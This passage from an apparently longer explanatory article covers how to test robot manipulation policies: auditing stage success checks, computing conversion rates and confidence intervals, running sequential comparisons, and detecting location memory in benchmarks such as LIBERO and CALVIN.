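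Zhou and colleagues found that the repair also brought the ranking of five policies in simulation closer to their ranking on a real robot. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the best four policies each succeeded in 20 to 24 of 30 real trials, and a few more trials could easily have reordered them.

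A third fault affects how to measure a lift. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes place objects partly inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 millimetres deep. The simulator pushes them out, in some cases at 1.38 metres per second, which is enough to send an object almost ten centimetres into the air. For a moment, the object is more than six centimetres up and unsupported, even though the robot hasn't moved. The objects come to rest before the policy takes over, so the fault hardly lowers success rates. But a tester should start measuring height only after the scene has settled.

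### An audit for stage checks

A tester can use the same ideas on a small set of checks without building a tool like SimAudit. The main work is to create two kinds of test case for every check: *near misses*, which come close to passing but must fail, and unusual but valid executions, which must pass. Here are some for "pick up the mug":

| Check | Near miss that must fail | Unusual execution that must pass |
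|---|---|---|
| Approach | The hand passes over the mug on its way to the bowl | The hand reaches the mug from behind |
| Contact | The fingers stop one centimetre short of the mug | The back of a finger touches the mug first |
| Grasp | The fingers close beside the mug and push it along | The fingers grip the handle |
| Lift | The robot tips the mug, but its edge stays on the table | The robot lifts the mug at an angle |
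| Hold | The mug slips out just before the required time is up | The hand keeps moving while it holds the mug |

The audit then goes like this:

1. Write down what each stage requires before rereading the code, and then list what the code accepts. Each difference suggests a test case.
2. Create the cases through the robot's own movements where possible. Record the result of the check at every time step, and keep the simulation running for at least a second after the first pass.
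3. Show the recordings to someone who has not read the code and ask whether the robot completed the stage. Add a plot of the contact forces, since a picture may not show a small gap.
4. Repair the check, run the demonstrations again, and keep every test case as a regression test. Rerun them after software updates too. Chen and colleagues found that a different version of LIBERO's physics engine changed the images that the policy received, and π0.5's success rate on one bowl task was 62% with one version and 88% with the other.
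5. Review a random sample of passes and failures from each policy's ordinary episodes.

Unusual executions can expose errors in checks that look sensible. The grasp formula requires at least 120 degrees between the finger forces, and it accepts an empty three-newton mug that each finger squeezes with five newtons. If coffee brings the mug's weight to six newtons, the same squeeze gives an angle of only about 118 degrees. The check then reports a failure, even though the fingers may still hold the mug securely. The tester could lower the limit to 100 degrees, then rerun the near misses to make sure that a push still fails.

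Wan and colleagues list agreement with human labels and a deliberate search for wrong scores as separate ways to test a checker. The constructed cases are a deliberate search, and can find a rare error that the random sample would miss. Such an error can become common if a policy learns to exploit it in training. The random sample gives a rough estimate of how often the check is wrong for the policies being tested. If a person reviews 50 random passes and finds no false pass, the true share of false passes could still be as high as about 6%.

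## Running the tests and counting the results

Once the checks work, the tester has to decide where each episode begins. In a *full-episode test*, the robot starts from the ordinary scene with the instruction "pick up the mug", and the checks record every stage as it happens. In a *prepared-start test*, the tester sets up the starting point of one stage, such as a mug already between the fingers, and the policy runs from there.

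A full-episode test tries each stage from the situations the policy itself reaches, but the later stages get few attempts. If a robot reaches the mug in 60 of 100 episodes and grips it in 30, the tester has only 30 attempts at lifting. Those 30 probably come from the easier scenes, where the mug stood close by with its handle turned to a convenient side, so the lift may look more reliable than it would if the robot could also grip the mug in the harder scenes.

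Prepared starts let the tester run as many lift attempts as needed, but the policy might never reach the prepared state on its own. If the tester centers the mug between the fingers and the policy usually grips it near the rim, the test will probably overstate how well the policy lifts. A prepared start can also put a policy at a disadvantage if it takes the last few camera images as input. An episode that begins halfway has no earlier images, so the tester has to supply them.

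A good compromise is to take the prepared states from the policy's own episodes. In a simulator, the tester can save the full state at the moment of the grasp and restart from it.

### Chained tasks in ManiSkill-HAB

Shukla and colleagues do something close to this in ManiSkill-HAB, their set of household tasks for the simulated Fetch robot. To test placing, they needed the robot to start with an object in its hand. They had no ready-made correct grasp for each object, so they trained the pick policies first and sampled grasps from them. In a place test, the robot starts within two metres of the goal, facing it, and holds the object in one of those grasps.

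The tests also chain the separate actions into three long tasks. In "tidy house", the robot moves five objects to new places. In "groceries", it takes two objects out of the fridge and puts one in. In "set table", it fetches a bowl from a drawer and an apple from the fridge, opening and closing both. The simulator moves the robot between locations, so driving is not tested. An action counts only if all the earlier ones in the chain succeeded.

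Multiplying the success rates of the separate actions gives what the researchers call an optimistic upper bound on the success rate of the whole chain. The table shows the approximate products for their specialised policies in the apartments used for training.

| Task | Actions in the chain | Pick alone | Place alone | Product for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy house | 5 picks, 5 places | 81.8% | 65.8% | about 4% |
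| Groceries | 3 picks, 3 places | 66.6% | 60.2% | about 6% |
| Set table | 2 picks, 2 places, 2 openings, 2 closings | 80.9% | 73.3% | about 19% |

The openings and closings in "set table" succeeded 83% to 89% of the time on their own, but even small failure rates add up over eight or ten actions.

The real chains did worse than the products. In "tidy house" and "set table" there was some gap, which the researchers attributed to possible problems at the handover between actions, or to the robot disturbing objects it had already placed. In "groceries", the success rate dropped sharply at the second pick from the fridge, probably because the first pick had pushed the other objects around. A separate pick test can't show this effect, because each episode starts with a tidy fridge. Starting the place tests from realistic grasps doesn't help either, because the problem is in the rest of the scene.

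A chain of actions can succeed more often than the product of the actions' separate success rates. Suppose half of all scenes are so easy that the robot always picks and places successfully, and the other half are so hard that it always fails at both. Each action alone has a success rate of 50%, so the product is 25%, but the robot completes the chain in 50% of episodes. The product is right only if success at one action doesn't affect the probability of success at the next, an assumption that Shukla and colleagues call incorrect. In their tasks, the damage from earlier actions evidently outweighed any gain from some scenes being easier for both actions.

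Separate tests did reveal one fault clearly. In the new apartments, the robot never closed the fridge, because the open door stood against a wall and the arm couldn't reach the handle. Closing the fridge is the last of the eight actions in "set table", and going by the separate success rates, the robot would reach it in at most about 23% of episodes. In a test with 20 full episodes, that would be four or five attempts at most, and a tester could easily have blamed the failures on bad luck.

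### Conversion rates

Full episodes allow an exact calculation that doesn't need the stages to be independent. Suppose a policy runs *N* episodes. It reaches the object in *R* of them, grasps it in *G* of those, and completes the task in *T* of those. Then:

- reach rate = R ÷ N
- reach-to-grasp conversion rate = G ÷ R
- grasp-to-task conversion rate = T ÷ G
- end-to-end success rate = T ÷ N = (R ÷ N) × (G ÷ R) × (T ÷ G)

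The last line is true for any counts because *R* and *G* cancel out. A *conversion rate* is the share of episodes passing one stage that also pass the next. Unlike the separate rates in ManiSkill-HAB, it covers only episodes that reached the stage, with the scene as the policy left it. If the first pick moves objects in the fridge, the conversion rate for the second pick includes the effect.

The stages have to be nested, meaning that every episode that passes a stage has also passed the ones before it. Suppose the instruction is "move the block to the pad", and a policy grasps the block in 40 episodes but succeeds in 50, because it sometimes pushes the block instead. The conversion rate would be 50 ÷ 40, or 125%. The tester should leave such a diagnostic stage out of the chain, or count the episodes with and without a grasp separately.

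### Where InDex gained its successes

*Bridging the Morphology Gap* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used conversion rates to find where a new method helped. Most VLAs learned from robots with two-finger grippers, and the researchers wanted to use them with a hand with a thumb and four fingers. Their system, InDex, first predicts how the arm should move and how far the hand should be closed at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1 called *grasp intent*. A second part of the policy turns this into movements of the individual fingers.

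The tests compared InDex, built on π0.5, with a version of π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations to control the hand directly. The four simulated tasks were lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, putting an object in a bin and fitting a nut onto a peg. Each policy ran 100 episodes per task, or 400 in total. A reach was counted when the hand entered a three-centimetre sphere around the object, and a grasp when the hand held the object securely for one second.

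| Stage | π0.5 | InDex |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the object | 304 of 400 (76.0%) | 371 of 400 (92.8%) |
| Grasped it after reaching | 224 of 304 (73.7%) | 353 of 371 (95.1%) |
| Completed the task after grasping | 201 of 224 (89.7%) | 343 of 353 (97.2%) |
| Completed the task, all episodes | 201 of 400 (50.3%) | 343 of 400 (85.8%) |

InDex was better at every stage. To estimate how much each improvement matters, we can replace one of π0.5's rates with InDex's and leave the other two alone:

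- With InDex's reach rate: 0.928 × 0.737 × 0.897 = about 61%
- With InDex's reach-to-grasp rate: 0.760 × 0.951 × 0.897 = about 65%
- With InDex's grasp-to-task rate: 0.760 × 0.737 × 0.972 = about 54%

The grasp therefore seems to have held π0.5 back the most, with the reach not far behind.

These three gains add up to about 30 percentage points, but the policies differ by 35.5. The rest comes from multiplying the stage rates, since a better grasp rate adds more successes when the hand reaches the object more often. Giving π0.5 only InDex's reach-to-grasp rate adds about 15 points, but the same change adds about 18 if π0.5 already has InDex's reach rate. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the difference among the stages.

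### Why the swap is only an estimate

The calculation assumes that one rate can change while the others stay the same. With InDex's reach rate, π0.5 would reach the object in 67 more episodes. Its reach-to-grasp rate comes from the 304 episodes in which it already reached the object, and the additional 67 may be harder. Its success rate would stay at 50% if it failed in all 67 and rise to 67% if it succeeded in all of them. The estimate of 61% lies between these limits, but where the true rate lies between them can't be determined from the counts alone.

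The 61% estimate may be slightly too high. π0.5's reach rate was lowest in the nut task, where InDex also improved it the most, from 57% to 87%. The nut task would therefore supply 30 of the 67 extra reaches, more than any other task. But a reach was least likely to lead to completion in that task. π0.5 completed it in only 25 of the 57 episodes in which it reached the nut, compared with 76 of 93 for the cube. If we do the calculation for each task and then average the results, the estimate falls to just under 60%. The estimate for the grasp hardly changes.

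Pang and colleagues also trained reduced versions of InDex, which is an intervention rather than a calculation. The table gives the results for two of them, with reach rates derived from the published figures.

| Version of InDex | Reach | Reach to grasp | Grasp to task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.8% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 85.8% |
| Without grasp intent | about 89% | 75.6% | 88.9% | 60.0% |
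| With a simpler network for the fingers | about 89% | 82.0% | 65.1% | 47.5% |

The two reduced versions reached the object equally often but then failed at different points. Without grasp intent, most failures came between reaching the object and grasping it. With the simpler finger network, the robot often grasped the object but then couldn't finish the task.

The version without grasp intent also looks much like the imagined π0.5 with a better reach. It reached the object far more often than π0.5, and its other two rates were about the same. This suggests that the additional scenes weren't much harder to grasp in. But this version also generated its finger movements differently from π0.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the additional scenes.

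A handover between policies would test the estimate more directly. Both policies control the same simulated arm and hand, so a tester could run InDex for the approach, switch to π0.5 as soon as the hand enters the sphere, and count the successes, then repeat the test with the roles reversed. If InDex grasps well only after its own approaches, part of its better grasp rate comes from arriving at a better angle, even though the reach check passes both kinds of approach. As with any prepared start, the weakness is that the second policy may start from a position it would never have reached alone.

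### Choosing the denominator

π0.5's grasp rate is 56% if we divide by all 400 episodes and 73.7% if we divide by the 304 in which it reached the object. Dividing by all episodes shows how many the robot had lost by that point, while dividing by the episodes that reached the stage shows how reliable the stage is once it begins. A paper that reports only "grasp success" without the denominator leaves the reader guessing between two quite different numbers.

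Conversion rates need care when a policy rarely reaches the stage in question. Pang and colleagues also tested a very simple version of π0.5, in which a small network calculated all the arm and hand movements directly. It completed only 4% of the 400 episodes. Yet its grasp-to-task rate was 66.7%, slightly above the 65.1% of InDex with the simpler finger network, which completed 47.5% of episodes. The published rates imply 16 completions from 24 grasps for the simple π0.5 version and 190 from 292 for InDex. Of the 16 completions, 13 were in the cube-lifting task, where little remains to do after the grasp. Testers should always give the counts next to a conversion rate so that readers notice such cases.

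Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RealDexUMI*, divide by all trials. They built a wearable device for recording demonstrations with a robot hand and trained policies on the recordings. For tasks with several steps, they count a step only if the robot completed all the earlier steps in the same trial. These are the results for three of the tasks, with 20 real trials each:

| Task | First step | Second step | Third step |
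|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a drawer | Open the drawer: 20 | Pick up the cube: 18 | Close the drawer: 17 |
| Move tea with tweezers | Grasp the tweezers: 17 | Pick up the tea: 16 | Put it in the cup: 16 |
| Put an egg in a pot | Open the carton: 15 | Pick up the egg: 14 | Put it in the pot: 14 |

The robot put the egg in the pot in 14 of 20 trials, or 70%. Every egg that it picked up ended up in the pot, and five of the six failures came from opening the carton. The rates for opening the carton (75%), picking up the egg (70%) and placing it (70%) are each out of all 20 trials. Multiplying them gives about 37%, which is too low because it counts the five unopened cartons three times. The researchers warn against treating these figures as independent success rates and don't average them.

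The results also don't show how the robot would have handled the eggs in the five cartons it failed to open. Tests that start with the carton already open could show this.

### What an average progress score hides

*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the stages into one score. CLAW learns about movement from videos that contain no record of the robot's commands, and the researchers used it to prepare policies for a real robot arm. In one task, the robot earns half a point for touching a package of ramen and half for pushing it to a target box. In the other, it earns half a point for grasping a bottle and half for lifting and releasing it into the right recycling bin. The published score is the average over 20 trials.

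A policy that always reaches the object but never finishes the task scores 0.5, as the researchers point out. A policy that completes half of its trials and never touches the object in the rest also scores 0.5.

A policy's score limits how many trials it can have completed. CLAW scored 0.85 on the ramen task, which is 34 of 40 possible half-points, so it must have completed between 14 and 17 of the 20 trials. The same policy without CLAW's preparation scored 0.65, which means between 6 and 13 completions. Because these ranges don't overlap, CLAW must have completed more trials.

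On the bottle task, the policy scored 0.88 with CLAW and 0.85 without it. These scores are consistent with 15 to 17 completions with CLAW and 14 to 17 without it, so the policy with the lower score may have recycled more bottles. Reporting two counts instead of one average would have shown which policy recycled more.

### How certain is a conversion rate?

If a robot reaches the mug in 12 of 20 trials and lifts it in 9 of those 12, its conversion rate is 75%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be quite different. Testers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would include the true rate.

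For pass-or-fail results, the *Wilson interval* is a good choice. It contains every possible true rate *p* for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away. The standard error is the typical random error for that *p*, √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where *n* is the number of attempts. If *x* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

(x + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(x × (1 − x) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

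With 9 lifts from 12 reaches, *n* is 12, because the other eight of the 20 trials contain no information about what happens after a reach. The interval runs from about 47% to 91%, so the robot could be losing the mug in about half of its reaches or in fewer than one in ten.

A simpler formula, which many textbooks give first, takes the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that same rate. It fails when every attempt succeeds. For the 14 eggs that all ended up in the pot, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, but 14 successes don't prove that the robot will never drop an egg. The Wilson interval runs from about 78% to 100%.

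Testing a later stage takes many full episodes because some fail before reaching it. A tester needs roughly 72 attempts to measure a conversion rate of about 75% to within ten percentage points either way. If the robot reaches the mug in 60% of trials, getting 72 grasp attempts takes 120 full episodes, or 72 with prepared starts. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the interval for the reach-to-grasp rate is about 68% to 78% for π0.5, based on 304 reaches, and 92% to 97% for InDex, based on 371. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

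These intervals account only for random variation between independent trials, not for mistakes by the success checker or the judge. They are also too narrow if the tester repeats a few layouts many times, because ten trials with the mug in the same spot provide less information than one trial in each of ten spots.

### Using the same starting scenes

When two policies run in the same starting scenes, neither gets an easier set, and the tester can also compare them scene by scene.

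Pang and colleagues used the same starting scenes for all policies, including on a real robot arm. There, π0.5 succeeded in 71 of 100 trials and InDex in 83. Whether a lead of 12 is convincing depends on how the successes match up:

- InDex may have succeeded in every scene where π0.5 did, and in 12 more. If the two policies were equally good, each scene with different results would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 12 to 0 would occur about once in 2,000 experiments.
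- The two policies may never have failed in the same scene. InDex would then have won 29 scenes and π0.5 17. Equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven in about one experiment in ten.

Both cases fit the published totals, so a paper that uses matched scenes should also report the number of scenes where each policy was the only one to succeed, which adds only two numbers.

Matching is harder for conversion rates because the policies reach the object in different scenes. The tester can limit the comparison to scenes where both policies reached it. In the simulated experiment, the policies reached the object in 304 and 371 of the 400 scenes, so both must have reached it in at least 275. This comparison is fairer to the stronger policy, whose conversion rate would otherwise include hard scenes where the weaker one never reached the object. But it leaves out those hard scenes,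 and even in a shared scene the two hands may arrive at different angles.

### Many comparisons at once

Testing each stage separately requires many comparisons, and some differences will look convincing by chance. Suppose a tester compares two equally good policies on five stages in each of four tasks, and calls a difference real if chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time. If the 20 comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false discovery would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

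The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the limit for each is 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the total risk below 5% even when the stages affect each other, as they do in a pick, but the tester needs more trials to confirm a real difference. It often makes more sense to choose one or two main comparisons before the first trial and treat the others as leads to follow up in a new experiment. The choice has to come first because a tester who reports only the most striking of 20 results has still made 20 comparisons.

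### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Testers on real robots also like to check the results as they come in and stop once one policy is clearly ahead. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the risk of a false discovery, because every check is another chance for a lucky streak to cross the significance threshold. *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, introduces a method that lets testers check after every trial and also works with partial-credit scores. Xu and Zhang have a different paper with the same main title.

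The method, N-SCORE, tests whether a new policy has a higher average score than an old one, with all scores between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets on the new policy:

1. The evidence starts at 1.
2. Before each pair of trials, the method chooses a stake between 0 and 1, using only the results of earlier pairs.
3. Both policies run once, and the method multiplies the evidence by 1 + stake × (new score − old score).
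4. If the evidence reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better. If it hasn't reached 20 by a limit set beforehand, there is no conclusion.

With a stake of 0.5, a pair in which the new policy completes the task and the old one makes no progress multiplies the evidence by 1.5. Eight such pairs in a row would be enough. If the old policy completes the task and the new one makes no progress, the evidence halves.

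The threshold of 20 corresponds to a permitted error of 5%. If the new policy is no better, the bets don't make money on average. Someone who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and makes only such bets has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding 20 dollars. This limit holds no matter how often they count their money, so the tester can check after every pair.

Partial credit speeds this up because fewer pairs end in a tie. If the new policy grasps the mug but drops it, and the old one never touches it, a pass-or-fail score records a tie. A progress score gives the new policy half a point more, so the pair adds to the evidence that the new policy is better.

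Snyder and colleagues applied the method to results from the Toyota Research Institute's large blind-trial study. They asked whether a policy with broad earlier training was better than one trained only on the task at hand. The progress scores had six to eight levels per task. They compared the method with STEP, which is designed for pass-or-fail results. The table gives the total trials needed for both policies, and each row covers five tasks.

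| Setting | Fixed number of trials | Pass or fail, with STEP | Progress score, with N-SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

In two of the real tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, the progress score led to a decision but 50 pass-or-fail results per policy did not. In one simulated task and one real task, neither score led to a decision.

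Most of this saving comes from the finer scores rather than from N-SCORE itself. With the same progress scores, an older general method, WSR, needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on the real robot. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on RoboArena, a collection of real-robot results from several laboratories. With a Bonferroni correction for comparing four policies at once, N-SCORE distinguished all four after 1,419 trials. WSR used 1,881 trials and still couldn't distinguish two of them.

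The guarantee holds only if the trials are independent and conditions don't change. If the fingertips wear out or sunlight reaches the table partway through the trials, the calculation no longer applies in the same way.

A test on progress scores compares average progress, but a robot's buyer may care more about how often the robot finishes the task. Suppose one policy always grasps the mug but never lifts it, and another lifts it in 40% of trials and never touches it in the rest. If the grasp and the lift each earn half a point, the first policy averages 0.5 and the second 0.4. With enough trials, N-SCORE would correctly show that the first has the higher average score, even though only the second ever completes the task.

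## Whether the robot approached the right object

In many robot datasets, each object is in nearly the same place in every demonstration. If the mug is always on the left and the bowl on the right, a policy can learn that "mug" means "go left" instead of learning what a mug looks like. We call this shortcut *location memory*.

Swapping the two objects, or asking for the bowl instead of the mug, can expose it. Three other changes to the test can too:

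- **Widen the placement:** let each object stand anywhere in a larger area.
- **Hold out pairs:** show the policy every object and every place in training, but save some combinations for the test.
- **Remove the instruction:** see what the robot does when nobody has asked for anything.

The tester should also log the first object the gripper touches or closes on, since the success checker's result doesn't show where the arm went.

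### Four levels of placement

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) widened the range of object positions over four levels. A simulated arm had an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker in front of it, and received an instruction such as "grasp the mug". At the first three levels, each object had its own region of the table. These regions were about the size of LIBERO's at the first level and grew at each of the next two. At the fourth level, the objects could be anywhere in the workspace.

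At each level, the researchers trained and tested SmolVLA, a small open VLA with 0.45 billion parameters. The demonstrations came from programs that received the exact position of every object. Each test had 100 episodes and three measures:

- **Success:** the robot has the requested object in its grasp at the end.
- **Grasp-anything:** the robot grasped at least one object, right or wrong, at any point.
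- **Reach:** the hand ends within five centimetres of the requested object.

| Placement | Area (cm) | Demonstrations | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small regions | 4 × 6 | similar to LIBERO | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Medium regions | 8 × 12 | 500 | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Medium regions | 8 × 12 | 1,000 | 42% | 54% | 100% |
| Large regions | 12 × 16 | 1,000 | 41% | 50% | 100% |
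| Large regions | 12 × 16 | 5,000 | 48% | 55% | 100% |
| Fully random | 35 × 50 | 10,000 | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Fully random | 35 × 50 | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 4% |

The paper gives two success rates for each of the middle levels. For medium regions, the rate is 42% in the overview and 37% in the main results, and for large regions it is 48% and 41%. The higher figures come from larger training sets. The policy seems to do slightly better with large regions than with medium ones in the main results because it had more training data for the large regions. With 1,000 demonstrations at both levels, the rates are 42% for medium regions and 41% for large ones. For the fully random scenes, the text gives the 2% success rate as the result of 100,000 demonstrations, but the detailed results show 2% with 10,000 and 1% with 100,000, so the extra data made no real difference.

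### Choosing wrongly or grasping badly?

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies mostly keep their grasping skill but fail to choose the object named in the instruction. The measures support only part of this conclusion.

Success fell by about 50 percentage points between the small and medium regions. The grasp-anything rate fell by nearly as much, while the reach rate stayed above 90%. So in most of the new failures, the robot's hand got close to the right object but grasped nothing. This looks like a grasping problem, and the researchers describe the levels with regions as limited by execution.

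The high reach rates can also mislead, because a policy can pass a five-centimetre check from memory. In a region of 4 by 6 centimetres, every point is within about 3.6 centimetres of the middle, so a hand that always went to the middle of the mug's region would pass every time, even with the cameras covered. If objects are spread evenly, going to the middle would pass at most 73% of the time with medium regions and 41% with large ones. SmolVLA reached the object every time with large regions, so it must have used the cameras to correct its aim. But the regions hardly overlapped, so it could have gone to the mug's region and then moved towards whatever object was there.

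Reach and grasp-anything both fell sharply when the objects could stand anywhere, with grasp-anything dropping to 12%. The researchers also ran a test with a single object, so the robot did not have to choose. SmolVLA reached the object in 38% of episodes and succeeded in 15%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding and grasping an object at all.

The robot also had trouble choosing the right object. With two objects on the table, it grasped something in 4 episodes and succeeded with the right object in 2. With three objects, these counts were 3 and 1; with four, 7 and 2; and with five, 12 and 2. Grasping objects at random would have produced about the same number of successes in each case. The counts are tiny, but they show no sign that the instruction influenced which object the robot grasped.

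### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

The held-out pairs of object and region give clearer evidence of location memory. Emukpere and colleagues used the small regions again, but trained SmolVLA with each object in only three of the five. They then tested it with each object in the other two. Every object and every region had appeared in training, and the regions were no harder to reach than before.

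| Object–region pairs | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The robot still grasped something in 31 of 100 episodes, but it never ended up with the right object. If it had chosen among the five objects at random, about six of those grasps would have been right, and the chance that none would be right is about one in a thousand. The robot more likely went to the places where the named object had stood in training, which now held other objects. A log of where the hand went could have confirmed this.

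SmolVLA could have achieved its perfect reach on familiar pairs without recognising the objects. If every scene contains all five objects, one per region, the training pairs allow only 12 or 13 arrangements, and SmolVLA could have learned each one as a whole. Remembering one place per object was not enough, because each object could be in any of three regions.

### A high score without reading

LIBERO uses a fixed public list of instructions, so a policy may not need to understand them as long as it can tell them apart. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a deliberately small policy of 90 million parameters. It has no language encoder, the part of a model that processes text, and was not previously trained on large robot datasets. Instead of the written instruction, it receives the task's index, a number that identifies the task.

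| LIBERO group | Small policy | OpenVLA (7 billion parameters) | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The small policy comes within one percentage point of the best result on three of the four groups. The researchers tuned it separately for each group and reported the best of several saved versions, which raises its scores somewhat.

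The index tells the policy exactly which task to do, so the experiment shows that LIBERO doesn't require reading, but not that a policy can manage without knowing the task. The policy also receives camera images and may well use them to find the objects. On RoboCasa, it succeeded in only 18.8% of episodes, compared with 79.2% for the best published policy, so the shortcut doesn't work on every benchmark. Jiang and colleagues claim only that a high LIBERO score is not, on its own, evidence of general ability.

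Their test on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, gives more direct evidence about location. Each CALVIN episode is a chain of five tasks, and the score is the average number completed. The training recordings start with the blocks anywhere within a range, but the standard test always puts them in the same positions. The researchers drew new positions from the training range and left everything else unchanged. X-VLA, the best of the three policies compared, fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and the other two fell by 0.75 and 0.50.

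All the new positions lay within the training range, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the drop. Drawing new task sequences while keeping the same block positions changed the scores by at most 0.11. Part of the drop could still be because the standard positions are easier than average. Either way, the usual score overstates how well these policies handle blocks elsewhere on the table.

Small gains on such benchmarks are also often uncertain. Jiang and colleagues checked whether papers claiming a new best result had shown a statistically significant gain, judging from the published averages alone. The averages were enough to establish significance for 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but confirming them would require the results of individual episodes.

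### Swapping objects and changing the request

A robot that returns to a mug's usual place after someone has moved the mug may do so because the scene looks like one in which it always goes there, or because it associates the word "mug" with that place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these explanations with two tests on tasks from LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own arrangement of groceries. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

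| Test | The scene decides | The name recalls a place | The policy finds the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the target with another object, same request | Target's old place | Target's old place | Target's new place |
| Same scene, request another object | Place of the scene's usual target | Place where the requested object stood in its own training task | Requested object's current place |

The swap alone can't separate the first two explanations, because both send the hand to the same place. The changed request can.

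The researchers tested six VLAs. After the swap, five closed the gripper almost only at the old place, where another object now stood. π0.5 usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. After the changed request, OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the place of the scene's usual target. The other three responded to the new request, but mostly by relying on memorized positions. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the requested object had stood in training, and π0.5 did so in most episodes.

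Even a log of where the gripper first closes can overstate how often the robot approached the right object. In two of the five swap tasks, the moved object ended up where a different training task had placed its own target, so the robot might have been repeating a movement from training. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases, π0.5's count fell from 42 to 29. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing positions that no training target has occupied.

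How far the object is moved also matters. In another test, the researchers moved a bowl, a wine bottle and a packet of cream cheese to new positions and left the old places empty. The table gives the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the right object.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
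| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Moving a mug by a hand's width would reveal OpenVLA-OFT's failure but not π0.5's. A thorough test therefore needs to move the object by several different distances, including to the far side of the table.

These tests show where the arm goes, but not whether the model has located the object. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking connections inside π0.5. The number of reaches fell from 29 to zero when they stopped the image-processing part from using the instruction, but rose to 64 when they instead blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movements. π0.5 had evidently located the moved object in some episodes where it went to the old place. In the original scenes, the policy with the direct route blocked still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict.

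The researchers then strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, without retraining the model. On LIBERO-PRO's version of the swap test, this raised π0.5's reach rate from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, which the model doesn't seem to recognise reliably by name.

### Altered instructions and familiar motions

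A robot that doesn't follow a new instruction may still do something it has practised. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) altered the instructions or moved the objects in LIBERO tasks and compared what π0.5 did with the motions in its training data. In one example, the instruction was to put a plate on the cabinet, but the robot neatly put the bowl there, as in a task it had learned.

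People labelled 381 such episodes. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of them and carried out a different task from its training in another 15%. Together with a few mixtures of familiar tasks, these familiar motions made up 69% of the episodes. The robot met the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27% and moved without any recognisable purpose in only 4%. For GR00T N1.7, the corresponding figures were 73% for familiar motions and 14% for the new requirement.

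The labels depend on human judgement, but a second person who labelled 117 of the episodes mostly agreed on which motions were familiar. The 69% includes changes for which a familiar motion could still be correct, such as moving the target by ten centimetres. Without those, the share rises to 87% of 291 episodes. However, the researchers designed the changes to expose the problem, so the percentages don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use.

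When the researchers only swapped two objects, π0.5 often went to the target's old place, but when they only shifted the target by ten centimetres, the hand followed it. The most informative cases were nine episodes in which they swapped the objects and also shifted the one that now stood in the target's old place. The hand followed the shifted object in all nine, although it was the wrong one. The policy seems to choose a rough destination from the instruction and then use the cameras to adjust to whatever is there. The same behaviour would explain how SmolVLA could reach its targets so reliably in Emukpere and colleagues' large regions.

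### Taking the instruction away

If a robot succeeds without an instruction, the scene must have been enough to identify the task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran three policies on LIBERO with the usual instructions and with empty ones.

| Policy | Instruction | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Usual | 99.2% | 92.4% | 98.8% |
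| OpenVLA-OFT | Empty | 96.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | Usual | 98.8% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| X-VLA | Empty | 60.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | Usual | 92.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| π0.5 | Empty | 22.0% | 62.0% | 6.0% |

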